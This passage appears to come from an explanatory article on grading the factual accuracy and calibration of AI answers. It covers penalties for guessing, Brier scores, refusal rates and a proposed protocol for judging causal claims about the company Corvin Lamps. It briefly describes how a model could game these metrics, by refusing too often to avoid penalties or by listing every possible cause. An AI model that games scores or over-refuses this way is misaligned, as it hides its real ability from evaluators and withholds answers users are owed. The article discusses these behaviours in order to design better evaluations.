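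The other 346 questions have no simple right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 compares each response with several good and flawed ones, using a written list of reasons to reject an answer, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a score. One question asks whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones in coastal forts, as an American army engineer might have discussed it in 1861. An answer can be rejected if the writer is too sure of how things will turn out. In a check of 90 pairs of answers, six human judges agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9%. The automatic judge is therefore about as reliable as another person, which isn't very reliable on such hard questions.

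Separate scores can reveal a trade-off that an overall grade would hide. Training GPT-4.1 on questions and answers from period books raised its score for sounding authentic from 11.9 to 88.4 out of 100, but lowered its score for filling gaps in passages from 65.6 to 38.9.

But Underwood and colleagues don't think style and substance can be completely separated. An 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model calls it the "primary driver". "Real cause" implies a single cause, but "primary driver" leaves room for others. A grader who ignored the difference as mere wording would miss a change in the causal claim, and the same can happen with an explanation of a bankruptcy.

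### Making a fluent guess cost more than "I don't know"

If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a model has nothing to lose by guessing. Subtracting c points for a wrong answer, and giving zero for "I don't know", changes this. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess has an expected score of:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × c

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with probability p of being right should guess only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a model has a 20% chance of correctly naming the founder of Corvin Lamps, a guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, however well it describes the founder's childhood. The model should be told the penalty in advance, because how cautious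 it should be depends on it.

Ignoring refusals can change a comparison considerably. FActScore leaves them out, and ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies. If each refusal counted as a biography with no supported claims, ChatGPT's score would fall from 58.3% to 50.0%, and its lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7. But that would be unfair too, because a refusal does less harm than an invented life story. Researchers can instead penalize wrong answers according to how much worse they consider them than refusals.

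Where a model gives a probability, researchers can use the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model states and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a false claim a 90% probability scores 0.81, while one that gives it 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards models for stating their uncertainty accurately. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.24 if it says 60%, but 0.33 if it says 90%.

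A model's reported confidence may not match its prose. It could report 60% confidence and still write that pride "undoubtedly" ruined a company, and the reader would see only the prose. Researchers therefore also need to grade the wording, although people disagree about what probability a word such as "likely" expresses.

A model can exploit these rules by refusing too often. If it always answers "I don't know", it scores zero, which is higher than the score of a model that often guesses wrong. Researchers should therefore report the share of questions each model answers, and mix answerable with unanswerable questions. Chronologic includes 62 questions that test whether a model declines when it should. One asks about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio textbook. The right response is "insufficient information", because this antenna didn't exist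 until the 1940s.

A model can also withhold individual claims instead of the whole answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each claim and removes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold using answers with labelled claims. The score depends on how closely a retrieved document resembles both the question and the claim. An invented causal link could survive this filter, since "The company closed because Olsen refused the loan" closely resembles a document that mentions the refusal and the closure without linking them.

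### A protocol for a factual answer shaped like a story

These methods can be combined to grade an answer that tells a story about real events. For Corvin Lamps, the protocol would work as follows:

1. Before seeing any answers, two people independently list the facts that a good answer needs and the causes that the evidence leaves open. They then settle their differences. Here they might list the original five facts and three possible causes: the lost customer, the price of aluminium and the refused loan.
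2. A program splits each answer into claims, keeping dates, amounts and hedges attached. It lists causal links separately, including those that the answer only implies. A person checks a sample.
3. A checker compares the claims and links with the records. The checker sees them in neutral wording but can consult the full answer if the context is unclear.
4. Several readers who haven't seen the records read the full answer and write down why the company closed. If they name a cause that isn't on the list of links, the answer has implied it.
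5. A separate grader scores the writing and has instructions to ignore accuracy.
6. Researchers test all the graders on plain and vivid versions of true and false answers. If they also collect readers' preferences, they correct these for length and formatting and report them separately from accuracy.

The table shows the main scores for the short answer in which the refused loan is to blame and for the neutral explanation from the beginning, according to which nobody can tell how much each event contributed.

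| Score | Answer that blames the loan | Neutral explanation | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | All | All | Tested against human labels, mainly for biographies |
| Listed facts included | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Fact lists exist for other questions |
| Supported causes of the closure | 0 of 1 | None claimed | Proposal, though Zheng and colleagues tested event order |
| Possible causes considered | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Proposal |
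| Confidence about the cause | Too high | Appropriate | Scoring rules are mathematically sound, but their use here is a proposal |

The two answers score the same on supported claims and on listed facts, where the first omits the aluminium price and the second omits Olsen's appointment. Only the scores for causes and confidence show that one of them invented an explanation. Averaging all the scores could hide this again, so researchers should report them separately.

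A model could get full marks for possible causes by listing every cause it can think of, so any it adds without evidence, such as fraud or a fire, should count as unsupported claims. Researchers can also ask whether the omissions would mislead a reader. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses a grader that sees all the facts from a news article and the subset that remains after models have discussed it, then decides whether the subset would give readers a seriously wrong understanding. The paper reports that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many facts remain.

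Confidence is hardest to score when nobody knows the true cause. A Brier score can't be calculated without a known outcome, and the records of Corvin Lamps don't provide one. Researchers could calibrate the protocol on invented companies whose records establish the cause, then remove some of the records and check whether models become less certain. For real cases without a known cause, the protocol can show only that an answer claims more than the evidence supports.

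The full protocol is a proposal, though researchers have tested some of its parts. In a first trial, researchers could insert unsupported causes into otherwise accurate answers, write a plain and a vivid version of each answer, and count how many of the inserted causes graders catch in each version. Two teams should also list the possible causes independently. If their lists differ widely, the score for possible causes will depend more on who wrote the list than on the answer.
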